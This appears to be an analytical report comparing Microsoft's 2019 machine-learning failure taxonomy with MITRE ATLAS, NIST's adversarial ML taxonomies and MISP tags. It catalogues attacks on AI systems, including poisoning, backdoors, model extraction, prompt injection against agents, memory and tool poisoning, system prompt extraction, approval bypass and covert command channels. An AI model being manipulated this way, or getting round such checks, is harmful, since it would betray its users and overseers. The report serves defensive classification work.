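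None of the more recent studies is comparable with the one from 2020. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) drew on the 2020 interviews but surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. They found a link between security education and concern about these attacks, which is plausible, but so small a sample is weak evidence for it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people in security operations about how they use language models, not how they protect them.

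The World Economic Forum's annual survey is much larger but less specific. Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector leaders, according to AB Magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. The Forum reports that the share of organisations assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. It wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services, so the survey isn't entirely independent of vendors. An assessment might also be anything from a full red-team test to a questionnaire for the supplier.

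| Study | Respondents | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | Staff at 28 organisations | Lacks the right tools | 22 of the 25 that answered |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 people, mostly practitioners | Has seen someone get around an AI system | 24, of whom five clearly described an attack on machine learning |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | 21 data scientists and engineers | Has implemented a defence | 1 |
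| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 12 professionals | Concern about attacks | Linked to security education |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | 804 leaders and experts | Organisation assesses the security of its AI tools | 64% |

### What changed after 2020

Awareness has probably grown, but these numbers don't measure by how much. In 2020, five of the 28 organisations (18%) had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. In 2022, 29% of Grosse and colleagues' respondents claimed some knowledge of it. That figure may be too high for practitioners in general, because the researchers recruited partly among users of a security tool, and some of the people they contacted declined because they felt they knew too little. In the 2023 interviews, slightly more than half the participants had heard of the subject, but some misunderstood it.

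There is much less evidence about budgets. No later figure is comparable to the 2020 count of six organisations that were ready to assign staff. A defence contractor told Mink and colleagues that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests why a small company might know about the problem and still do nothing.

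Tools have improved the most. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues could name a few research libraries for testing models, whereas a team can now choose between several free tools from Microsoft alone. However, most of these tools find weaknesses and leave the team to fix them. Practitioners may also not hear about a tool after its release. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox was already available in 2020, but none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of a ready-made defence they could use. Several said they would look first in the software and cloud services they already used, so adding protections there might help more than releasing another separate tool.

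Practice seems to have changed more slowly than tools. The increase the World Economic Forum reported is encouraging, but it is based on organisations' own accounts. Few of the AI vendors in the 2025 study by Piao and colleagues mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. A company can test its models thoroughly without saying so in a public policy, but an outsider who finds a flaw still needs to know where to report it.

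## From Microsoft's attack list to MITRE ATLAS

One gap the 2020 interview study identified was the lack of a shared, searchable catalogue of attacks on machine learning. In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE (a US non-profit research organisation) and 11 other organisations released such a catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. They based its layout on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks. By October 2021 the matrix had become ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which MITRE still maintains.

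### Who made the matrix

MITRE names the other 11 organisations as Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. MITRE's *Contributors* page lists 13 people from Microsoft, five from MITRE and four from NVIDIA. It gives names and employers but not tasks, so it doesn't show who wrote which entry. Two of the 13 Microsoft contributors, Siva Kumar and Snover, had also helped write the 2019 failure list.

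The case studies are better evidence of who supplied what. At least seven of those in the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) date from 23 October 2020, when the collection began. Microsoft's red teams carried out the attacks in two of these, and MITRE's red team carried out a third, against a commercial face identification service. A fourth is about Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. The other three describe work by outside researchers, including the attack on Proofpoint's email filter.

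Microsoft says it also contributed two lessons from experience: attackers who copy a model tend to go on to evade it, and they combine attacks on models with ordinary methods such as phishing. Charles Clancy of MITRE said his organisation could be a neutral party that companies would trust with reports of real incidents.

Neither announcement says that the matrix came from the 2019 list. Microsoft's post mentions the list only as a separate resource for engineers and policymakers. Some influence is very likely because the two projects share authors. But both could have drawn on the same published research, so an attack's presence in both doesn't prove that one copied the other.

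### From kinds of failure to stages of an attack

The 2019 list has one entry for each kind of failure. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) explains that each column in the matrix is a tactic, such as reconnaissance, and each cell is a technique for achieving it. ATLAS now has 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

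Under the 2019 list, the gang that confirmed its own gift-card payments carried out a poisoning attack. In ATLAS, the bank's analyst could record three techniques: Establish Accounts (AML.T0021), Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) and Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000). She has an earlier chance to catch the gang if she looks for the first, because 60 new accounts appear before any false label reaches the training data. MITRE's description of poisoning also mentions manipulated feedback, which fits the "Was this you?" button.

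She also gets suggested mitigations, case studies, and identifiers that analysts at other companies will recognise. If she already uses ATT&CK, the format will be mostly familiar.

Unlike Microsoft's 2019 list, ATLAS doesn't label each technique by whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, or state whether it violates traditional access controls. Those labels were the part of the list that a lawyer could use most directly. ATLAS is also much longer, with 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. A design team can read through Microsoft's eleven attacks in a meeting, but it would need to filter ATLAS's 178 entries first.

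### Where the eleven attacks went

The matches below are an interpretation of the descriptions in the July 2026 release. The last column gives MITRE's rating of the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) announced this field in September of that year. Feasible means that a technique has worked in research, Demonstrated is the next level, and Realized means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents.

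| 2019 attack | Closest ATLAS techniques | Match | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043); Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Split | Realized; Realized |
| Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Direct | Realized |
| Model inversion | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) | Direct | Feasible |
| Membership inference | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Direct | Feasible |
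| Model stealing | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002); Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) | Split | Realized; Demonstrated |
| Reprogramming | None | No counterpart | – |
| Physical adversarial example | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), with Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) and Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Merged with perturbation, with the physical steps split off | Realized; Demonstrated; Demonstrated |
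| Malicious provider | None | No counterpart | – |
| Supply-chain attack | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Split | Realized; Realized |
| Backdoor | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000); Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Split | Demonstrated; Demonstrated |
| Exploited software dependency | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049); Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106); Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) | Split | Realized; Demonstrated; Demonstrated |

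Most of the splits arise because MITRE organises its catalogue by attack stage. It has one entry for poisoning a model to plant a backdoor and another for triggering the backdoor. It describes the two forms of model theft in nearly the same words, but one is for attackers who want the model itself and the other is for those who need a copy to prepare another attack. This fits Microsoft's observation that theft often leads to evasion.

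The software entry is easy to misfile under ATLAS's AI Software sub-technique (AML.T0010.001), which covers tampered or malicious packages. If an attacker uses an accidental bug in a legitimate package, as with the landlord's photo library, one of the exploitation techniques fits better.

ATLAS barely covers reprogramming. LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) could include a user who gets a chatbot to do unrelated work, but nothing in ATLAS describes making an image classifier count squares. MITRE mentions "resource hijacking" in its entry on running up a victim's bills but doesn't give it its own technique. The malicious provider is a more serious omission. ATLAS covers suppliers' products that harm a customer, but no technique describes a hired trainer who recovers private data from the finished model.

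The 2019 list didn't rank threats, but the evidence ratings could help the bank rank its own. Model extraction has the highest rating, while model inversion and membership inference have the lowest. For extraction, MITRE cites Anthropic's account of campaigns in which attackers train a model on another model's answers, using resellers to spread their queries over many accounts. A low rating is weak evidence of safety, because a victim may never notice that someone has inferred a training record.

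MITRE left out all six unintentional failures. ATLAS defines each tactic by an adversary's goal, so it has no entries for reward hacking or distributional shift. It includes a model's mistakes only when somebody exploits them. For example, an attacker can look for software package names that a language model invents, then publish malicious packages under those names (AML.T0060). If the bank's fraud detector gets worse because customers change their habits, the 2019 list covers the problem but ATLAS doesn't.

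### A Microsoft exercise in both schemes

One of Microsoft's two original case studies, AML.CS0010, describes an exercise in which the company's AI Red Team tried to disrupt an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The testers found a valid account, took data out and used adversarial examples offline and against the live service. The table lists those steps in a plausible order and matches each to a technique by its description.

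| Step | ATLAS | 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| Find a valid account | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | No entry |
| Take data out of the network | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | No entry |
| Prepare altered inputs offline | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Perturbation |
| Use them against the live service | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Perturbation |
| Disrupt the service | Impact tactic (AML.TA0011) | Loss of availability, though perturbation comes under integrity |

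An engineer who used only the 2019 list would file the exercise under perturbation and might respond by making the model more robust. She could overlook the account, which may have been the easiest place to stop the attack. The list also classifies perturbation as not violating traditional access controls. Altering a query doesn't violate them, but an outsider who used somebody else's account would have.

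ATLAS adds much less in Microsoft's other case, AML.CS0011, where the testers set out to have an automated system keep altering an image until a model misclassified it. Microsoft's term "perturbation" already describes nearly the whole attack. ATLAS's longer catalogue is most useful when an attack has several steps and the model is only one of the targets.

### How real the attacks are

Microsoft described the matrix as grounded in real attacks, meaning methods that it and MITRE had judged effective against production models. That is a lower standard than evidence that criminals use these methods. MITRE classes ten of the ATLAS case studies numbered 3 to 17 as exercises and the other five as incidents.

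In one of those incidents, two people in China got past a tax office's face recognition with a hijacked camera feed and fraudulently collected $77 million. In another, a man in California wore wigs to match the photos on fake driving licences and obtained at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. In a third, an outside researcher was able to enter a misconfigured code repository at the face recognition company Clearview AI. The researcher could have tampered with training data, but the case study doesn't report that anybody did.

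When MITRE and Microsoft launched the matrix, Microsoft warned that attacks on machine learning were increasing. MITRE's Clancy was less alarmed. He thought people often overstated the risks of AI, and said that AI typically wasn't an attacker's first way in.

### ATLAS in 2026

MITRE's *Feedback and Contact Information* called the matrix a "first-cut attempt" and asked readers to help fill the gaps. MITRE's *October 2021* release notes list 30 techniques and 15 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques and 42 case studies as of November 2025. The July 2026 release has 101 techniques.

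Some of this growth comes from better coverage of old threats, although Vectra AI, a security company, attributes it to AI threats evolving ever faster. In October 2025, for instance, MITRE added a technique that ATT&CK already covered, the theft of stored passwords from an operating system. By MITRE's labels, 32 of the 101 techniques apply only to ordinary enterprise systems. Another 34 apply only to generative AI or agents, which Microsoft didn't have in mind when it wrote the 2019 list.

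MITRE developed the agent techniques of September 2025 with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2 Release* (May 2026) announced that one of the Center's projects had helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with wider coverage of agents and language models. The July release divides poisoned agent tools into three kinds by whether the attacker changes a tool's description, its code or the answers it returns. It also covers tampering with the template that assembles a model's prompt, which can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

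The newer ATLAS entries let an analyst describe prompt injection attacks in more detail. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot would involve at least three techniques, one each for the email (AML.T0093), the hidden instructions (AML.T0051.001) and the image address that carried the data out (AML.T0077). A defender could try to block any of these steps. ATLAS also lists system prompt extraction as a technique (AML.T0056), although it is out of scope in Microsoft's severity ratings.

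CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* recommends that analysts note which ATLAS release they use. ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), but ATLAS still listed it as one tactic in July. The July release also contains a wrong link. An entry on using stolen browser cookies links to AML.T0103, which covers launching an AI agent, instead of AML.T0113, which covers stealing the cookies.

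### Did Microsoft's work on agents feed into ATLAS?

Microsoft published its memory-poisoning experiment in April 2025, and MITRE created a technique for memory poisoning five months later. The timing is consistent with MITRE having drawn on Microsoft's work, but MITRE's entry cites no sources, and MITRE named Zenity as its collaborator on that release. Comparing other failures in Microsoft's taxonomy with ATLAS makes it seem less likely that MITRE simply followed Microsoft.

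| Microsoft's failure | Published by Microsoft | Closest ATLAS technique | Created in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | April 2025 | Memory (AML.T0080.000) | September 2025 |
| Human approval bypass | April 2025 | None of its own | – |
| Session context contamination | June 2026 | Thread (AML.T0080.001) | September 2025 |
| Capability disclosure | June 2026 | Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | September 2025 |
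| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | June 2026 | AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) | November 2025 |
| Abuse of MCP and plugins | June 2026 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | March 2026 |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | June 2026 | None of its own | – |

MITRE had a similar technique first for four of the five failures from June 2026. Microsoft may have learned from ATLAS, or both may have responded to the same published attacks. Human approval bypass was prominent in Microsoft's tests but still has no technique of its own in ATLAS, though several entries mention ways to avoid or disable confirmation.

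Microsoft's security researchers made a clearer contribution in November 2025, when they reported SesameOp, a backdoor that used an OpenAI service to exchange commands with its operator. The following month, MITRE added an ATLAS entry for the technique of hiding an attacker's commands in normal AI traffic (AML.T0096). The entry cites only Microsoft's report.

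## What governments, standards bodies and industry groups took up

A later government document might resemble Microsoft's 2019 failure list because its authors copied the list, because Microsoft staff helped write it, or because both groups read the same research. Four grades of evidence help to separate these explanations, from strongest to weakest:

- Direct reuse means that somebody copied Microsoft's categories or wording.
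- Joint authorship means that Microsoft staff helped write the document. They could have brought their ideas with them, but only a comparison can show whether they did.
- Citation means that the authors knew of Microsoft's work, though they may have used it for something else.
- Similar wording without acknowledgement counts only if the document really is later and no earlier source has the same wording.

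Siva Kumar and colleagues claimed little originality for the individual entries on their list. They cited two earlier works on attacks and two on accidents, and presented their list as the one that combined the two subjects. A later document that includes data poisoning may therefore not have drawn on Microsoft's list at all. The features Microsoft added, such as the combined list and the column on whether an attack violates access controls, are better signs of its influence.

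### A full copy, including a mistake

MISP, an open-source platform that organisations use to share information about attacks, offers all seventeen failures in Microsoft's taxonomy as machine-readable tags. Analysts can attach these tags to incident reports so that other organisations' software can find and sort the reports. The tags keep Microsoft's division into intentional and unintentional failures, most of its numbering and nearly all of its one-line summaries. They also state whether Microsoft considers each of the eleven attacks a violation of access controls.

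MISP's tags link to Microsoft's page, but the copying would be clear even without the link because one tag repeats a mistake from Microsoft's summary. Both wrongly attribute natural adversarial examples to "hard negative mining".

The copy also has new mistakes. The tag for physical adversarial examples has the description for reprogramming, so an analyst who relied on the descriptions could easily file sunglasses designed to fool facial recognition under the wrong attack. Two tags are numbered 10, and none is numbered 11.

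MISP's version keeps the names and summaries but leaves out the examples, the attacker's knowledge, and the labels for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It has no tag for prompt injection, so an analyst reporting an attack like EchoLeak would have to settle for the reprogramming tag or use a different set of tags. The tags clearly show that Microsoft's list reached another organisation's tools, but they are weak evidence that it changed how analysts work, because a tag can exist without anyone using it.

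### NIST's first draft came before Microsoft's list

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its own draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), on 30 October 2019, and Microsoft's list is dated the following month. Tabassi and colleagues searched for surveys of the field by keyword, reviewed more than a dozen and relied mainly on five from 2018, including one by Biggio and Roli and another by Papernot and colleagues. None of the draft's 30 references is to a Microsoft document.

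The draft already covered five of the eleven attacks in Microsoft's taxonomy: poisoning, membership inference, model inversion, evasion (which Microsoft calls perturbation) and extraction (which it calls model stealing). It also treated physical sensors as a possible target.

The dates don't quite settle the matter, because Microsoft had tried out its 2018 version with outside organisations that it didn't name. If those included NIST or MITRE, where four of the draft's five authors worked, the authors could have seen Microsoft's list early. But Tabassi and colleagues gave a published source for nearly every term in their glossary, so all the terms can be explained without an early look at the list.

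The NIST draft and Microsoft's threat-modelling guide, which came out within weeks of each other, also recommend many of the same defences, including adversarial training, feature squeezing, data sanitization, Reject on Negative Impact, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption. Researchers had already bypassed feature squeezing by then, and in the NIST draft Tabassi and colleagues warned that an attacker who trains a substitute model may defeat several of these defences. Neither team had much time to copy the other, so the most likely explanation for the overlap is that both had read the same research. The draft and Microsoft's list both cite a 2018 survey by Chakraborty and colleagues.

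Tabassi and colleagues separated an attack's consequences from the attacker's aims, because the harm also depends on the defences. If a bank notices that a gang has planted false labels and holds back its new fraud detector, the gang fails to get its payments through, but the bank is left using an older model. Microsoft's AI Red Team later recorded the actor and the impact separately too. This resemblance alone is no reason to think that Microsoft borrowed the idea, just as a resemblance alone is no reason to think that NIST borrowed from Microsoft.

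NIST had time to incorporate Microsoft's list before finalising the draft. Public comments were originally due on 16 December 2019, and NIST (2019) later gave the deadline as 30 January 2020. But NIST never finalised the draft. In March 2023 it withdrew it and published a replacement draft by Oprea and Vassilev (2023), neither of whom had written the first one.

### What changed by 2025

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) expanded the replacement into a much longer report. It shares its main title, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with the 2020 interview study by Microsoft staff, but the two are unrelated. When the report came out, its six authors worked at NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. None worked at Microsoft, although Hyrum Anderson of Cisco had previously worked on machine learning security there.

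The table compares Microsoft's eleven attacks with both NIST documents. The matches are an interpretation based on names and descriptions. The last column uses the 2025 report's index.

| Microsoft, November 2019 | NIST draft, October 2019 | NIST, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Evasion | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| Poisoning | Poisoning | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013); Targeted Poisoning (NISTAML.024) |
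| Model inversion | Inversion | Reconstruction (NISTAML.032) |
| Membership inference | Membership inference | Membership Inference (NISTAML.033) |
| Model stealing | Extraction | Model Extraction (NISTAML.031) |
| Reprogramming | None | None of its own |
| Physical adversarial example | A possible target, not a separate attack | None of its own |
| Malicious provider | None | None of its own |
| Supply-chain attack | None | Supply Chain Attacks (NISTAML.05) |
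| Backdoor | None | Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) |
| Exploited software dependency | None | None of its own |

Some of the identifiers may change. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported an error on the page that lists attacks on predictive models and planned to correct it in a later revision.

Microsoft listed backdoors and supply-chain attacks in 2019 and NIST added them later, as one would expect if NIST had borrowed them. But for backdoors, Vassilev and colleagues cite the stop-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, which is also Microsoft's example, and they could have learned about it without Microsoft. Their references on supply chains include a 2024 Google paper on securing AI software.

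In its chapter on generative AI, NIST classed both poisoned data and poisoned models as supply-chain attacks, whereas Microsoft gave training data its own entry. NIST's grouping suits a company that builds on a language model someone else trained on public web pages, because the training data is part of what that company gets from its supplier.

NIST's treatment of poisoning is stronger evidence that it did not simply follow Microsoft. Microsoft filed all poisoning under integrity, even the warfarin experiment, which the researchers who ran it had called an attack on availability. NIST's index for predictive models is closer to the researchers' view, with general data poisoning under availability and targeted and backdoor poisoning under integrity. One of those researchers, Alina Oprea, had influenced Microsoft's taxonomy through this experiment before she helped write the NIST report.

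### What NIST cites from Microsoft

Neither the 2019 failure list nor the threat-modelling guide appears in Vassilev and colleagues' references under its lead author or Microsoft. They do cite Microsoft's 2020 interview study, so they knew of work built on the failure list.

NIST's references include other work by people behind Microsoft's guidance. Emre Kiciman, who helped write the threat-modelling guide, co-wrote a cited paper on defending language models against instructions hidden in outside content. Andrew Paverd, who announced Microsoft's 2023 severity classification, co-wrote another on privacy attacks. NIST also cites Microsoft's Azure AI Red Team. These references show that NIST was following Microsoft's research, but they concern later topics and don't show that NIST adopted anything from 2019.

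A citation can also be incidental. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues cites the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its opening sentence, to support the statement that AI systems have been spreading around the world for several years. This doesn't show that NIST shares the commission's views on attacks.

A document could still have drawn on Microsoft's work without citing it. Tabassi and colleagues wrote that the references in their 2019 glossary weren't meant to credit whoever had first used a term. Ideas can also spread indirectly. The 2025 report cites four countermeasures from ATLAS, which Microsoft helped start. Two of them, limiting queries and making a model's output less precise, were in Microsoft's 2019 guide. But Tramèr and colleagues had studied less precise output as a defence against model theft in 2016, so that idea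 could have come from them.

Even Tay appears in NIST's references through a magazine article in IEEE Spectrum.

### How much comes from shared research

The research behind most of these entries is older than Microsoft's list. Microsoft helped explain data poisoning to engineers, but it didn't discover it. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure, in a paper that Tabassi and colleagues cite for the term "causative attack", an older name for poisoning. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues described how to subvert a spam filter by exploiting the way it learns.

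Microsoft's bibliography doesn't include the surveys by Biggio and Roli or by Papernot and colleagues, so the rival explanation can't be that everybody read the same two papers. The overlap is in the individual experiments. Siva Kumar and colleagues and the 2025 NIST authors cite the same research team for each of four attacks:

| Attack | Research that both cite |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | Jagielski and colleagues, 2018, with Oprea and Biggio among the authors |
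| Model inversion | Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015 |
| Membership inference | Shokri and colleagues, 2017 |
| Backdoor | Gu and colleagues, in versions from 2017 and 2019 |

People also move between these groups. Before Giorgio Severi led Microsoft's memory-poisoning experiment, he and Oprea co-wrote two papers on poisoning, and the NIST report cites both. In a field this small, two documents can agree because their authors know each other's work, even if neither team used the other's taxonomy.

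Shared research therefore explains NIST's work better than direct influence from Microsoft does. It accounts for the categories, examples and defences, and for the points where NIST differs from Microsoft. Microsoft may still have directly influenced the supply-chain category, but the available evidence can be explained without it.

### Microsoft's vocabulary didn't become the standard one

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, but other terms prevailed for several attacks. NIST used "evasion" and "extraction" in 2019 and kept both in 2025. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes techniques called Evade AI Model and Extract AI Model, even though Microsoft helped found it. Microsoft itself used "evasion" for the attacks in Counterfit.

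The same thing happened with prompt injection through outside content. Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection, while NIST calls it indirect prompt injection, a term Greshake and colleagues used in the title of a 2023 paper. Kiciman and his co-authors also used "indirect" in their title.

The two sources also define an attacker's knowledge differently. In their 2019 draft, Tabassi and colleagues reserved "white box" for attackers with complete knowledge, while Microsoft also applies it to those who know only the algorithm. An engineer who reads that an attack is white-box therefore has to check which definition the writer used.

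### Two likelier cases of influence

NSCAI, a temporary body that advised the US president and Congress, published *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. The failures it treats as particular to machine learning include entries 12 to 15 on Microsoft's list, from reward hacking to natural adversarial examples. The first three are weak evidence of borrowing from Microsoft, since Amodei and colleagues had grouped them in 2016, but natural adversarial examples come from separate research on image recognition. Microsoft had already listed all four together, so its list is a likely source. Judged on wording alone, the link gets the weakest of the four grades, but a reference to Microsoft in the document would make it a citation.

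*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) cites Microsoft's list and proposes adding its eleven attacks to the Common Weakness Enumeration. The proposal alone doesn't show that they were adopted.

Many other bodies have published on AI security, including ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), ETSI (a European standards organisation) and OWASP (an industry group known for its lists of software risks). The UK and US cyber agencies led joint guidelines in 2023, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers cybersecurity. The shared subject alone doesn't show that Microsoft influenced any of this work. Public bodies also learn from each other. For example, Vassilev and colleagues cite both an ETSI report on countermeasures and machine learning principles from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

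### Which ideas others share

Poisoning and supply-chain attacks are now standard categories. Microsoft was early to include supply-chain attacks in a list for working engineers, and it may have helped make them familiar through ATLAS.

Like Marshall and colleagues, who warned about compromised training data, NIST also treats the data as a part of a machine learning system that needs protection. Tabassi and colleagues did so in 2019, and the 2025 report does the same. Microsoft turned this idea into questions for a design review. NIST had less reason to include such questions because it was writing a taxonomy.

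Microsoft and NIST also share the idea of rating severity by impact, which comes from an older source. Tabassi and colleagues took their approach to risk from a 2012 NIST guide that considered both the harm and its likelihood. They suggested that severity levels could be used within each kind of harm but didn't set any. Vassilev and colleagues declined to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application. Neither NIST document has a counterpart to Microsoft's bug bar.

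NIST did not adopt Microsoft's practice of listing attacks and accidents together. Tabassi and colleagues excluded design flaws and biased data from their draft because research on adversarial machine learning doesn't cover them. Vassilev and colleagues excluded ordinary inaccuracy for the same reason. The 2019 glossary does define "distribution drift", in which the data a model receives differs from its training data, but the taxonomy itself doesn't include the term. MITRE also left accidents out of ATLAS.

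There is a reasonable case for separate documents, because specialists in bias need different methods from specialists in attacks. NIST published a report on bias in AI in 2022. But an engineer then has to know which kind of problem she has before she can choose a document. If the bank's fraud detector suddenly starts missing stolen cards, she may not yet know whether a gang supplied false labels or people changed how they shop.

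| Document | Grade of evidence | What it shares with the 2019 list | Influence of the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP tags | Direct reuse | All seventeen failures | Certain |
| ATLAS | Joint authorship | Most of the eleven attacks | Very likely |
| *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* | Citation | The eleven attacks, as candidates for another catalogue | Certain, but only a proposal |
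| *Key Considerations* | At least similar wording | Four of the six accidental failures | Likely |
| NIST draft, 2019 | None | Five attacks | Unlikely, since the draft came first |
| NIST report, 2025 | Citation of other Microsoft work | Seven attacks | Possible, but shared research explains the overlap better |
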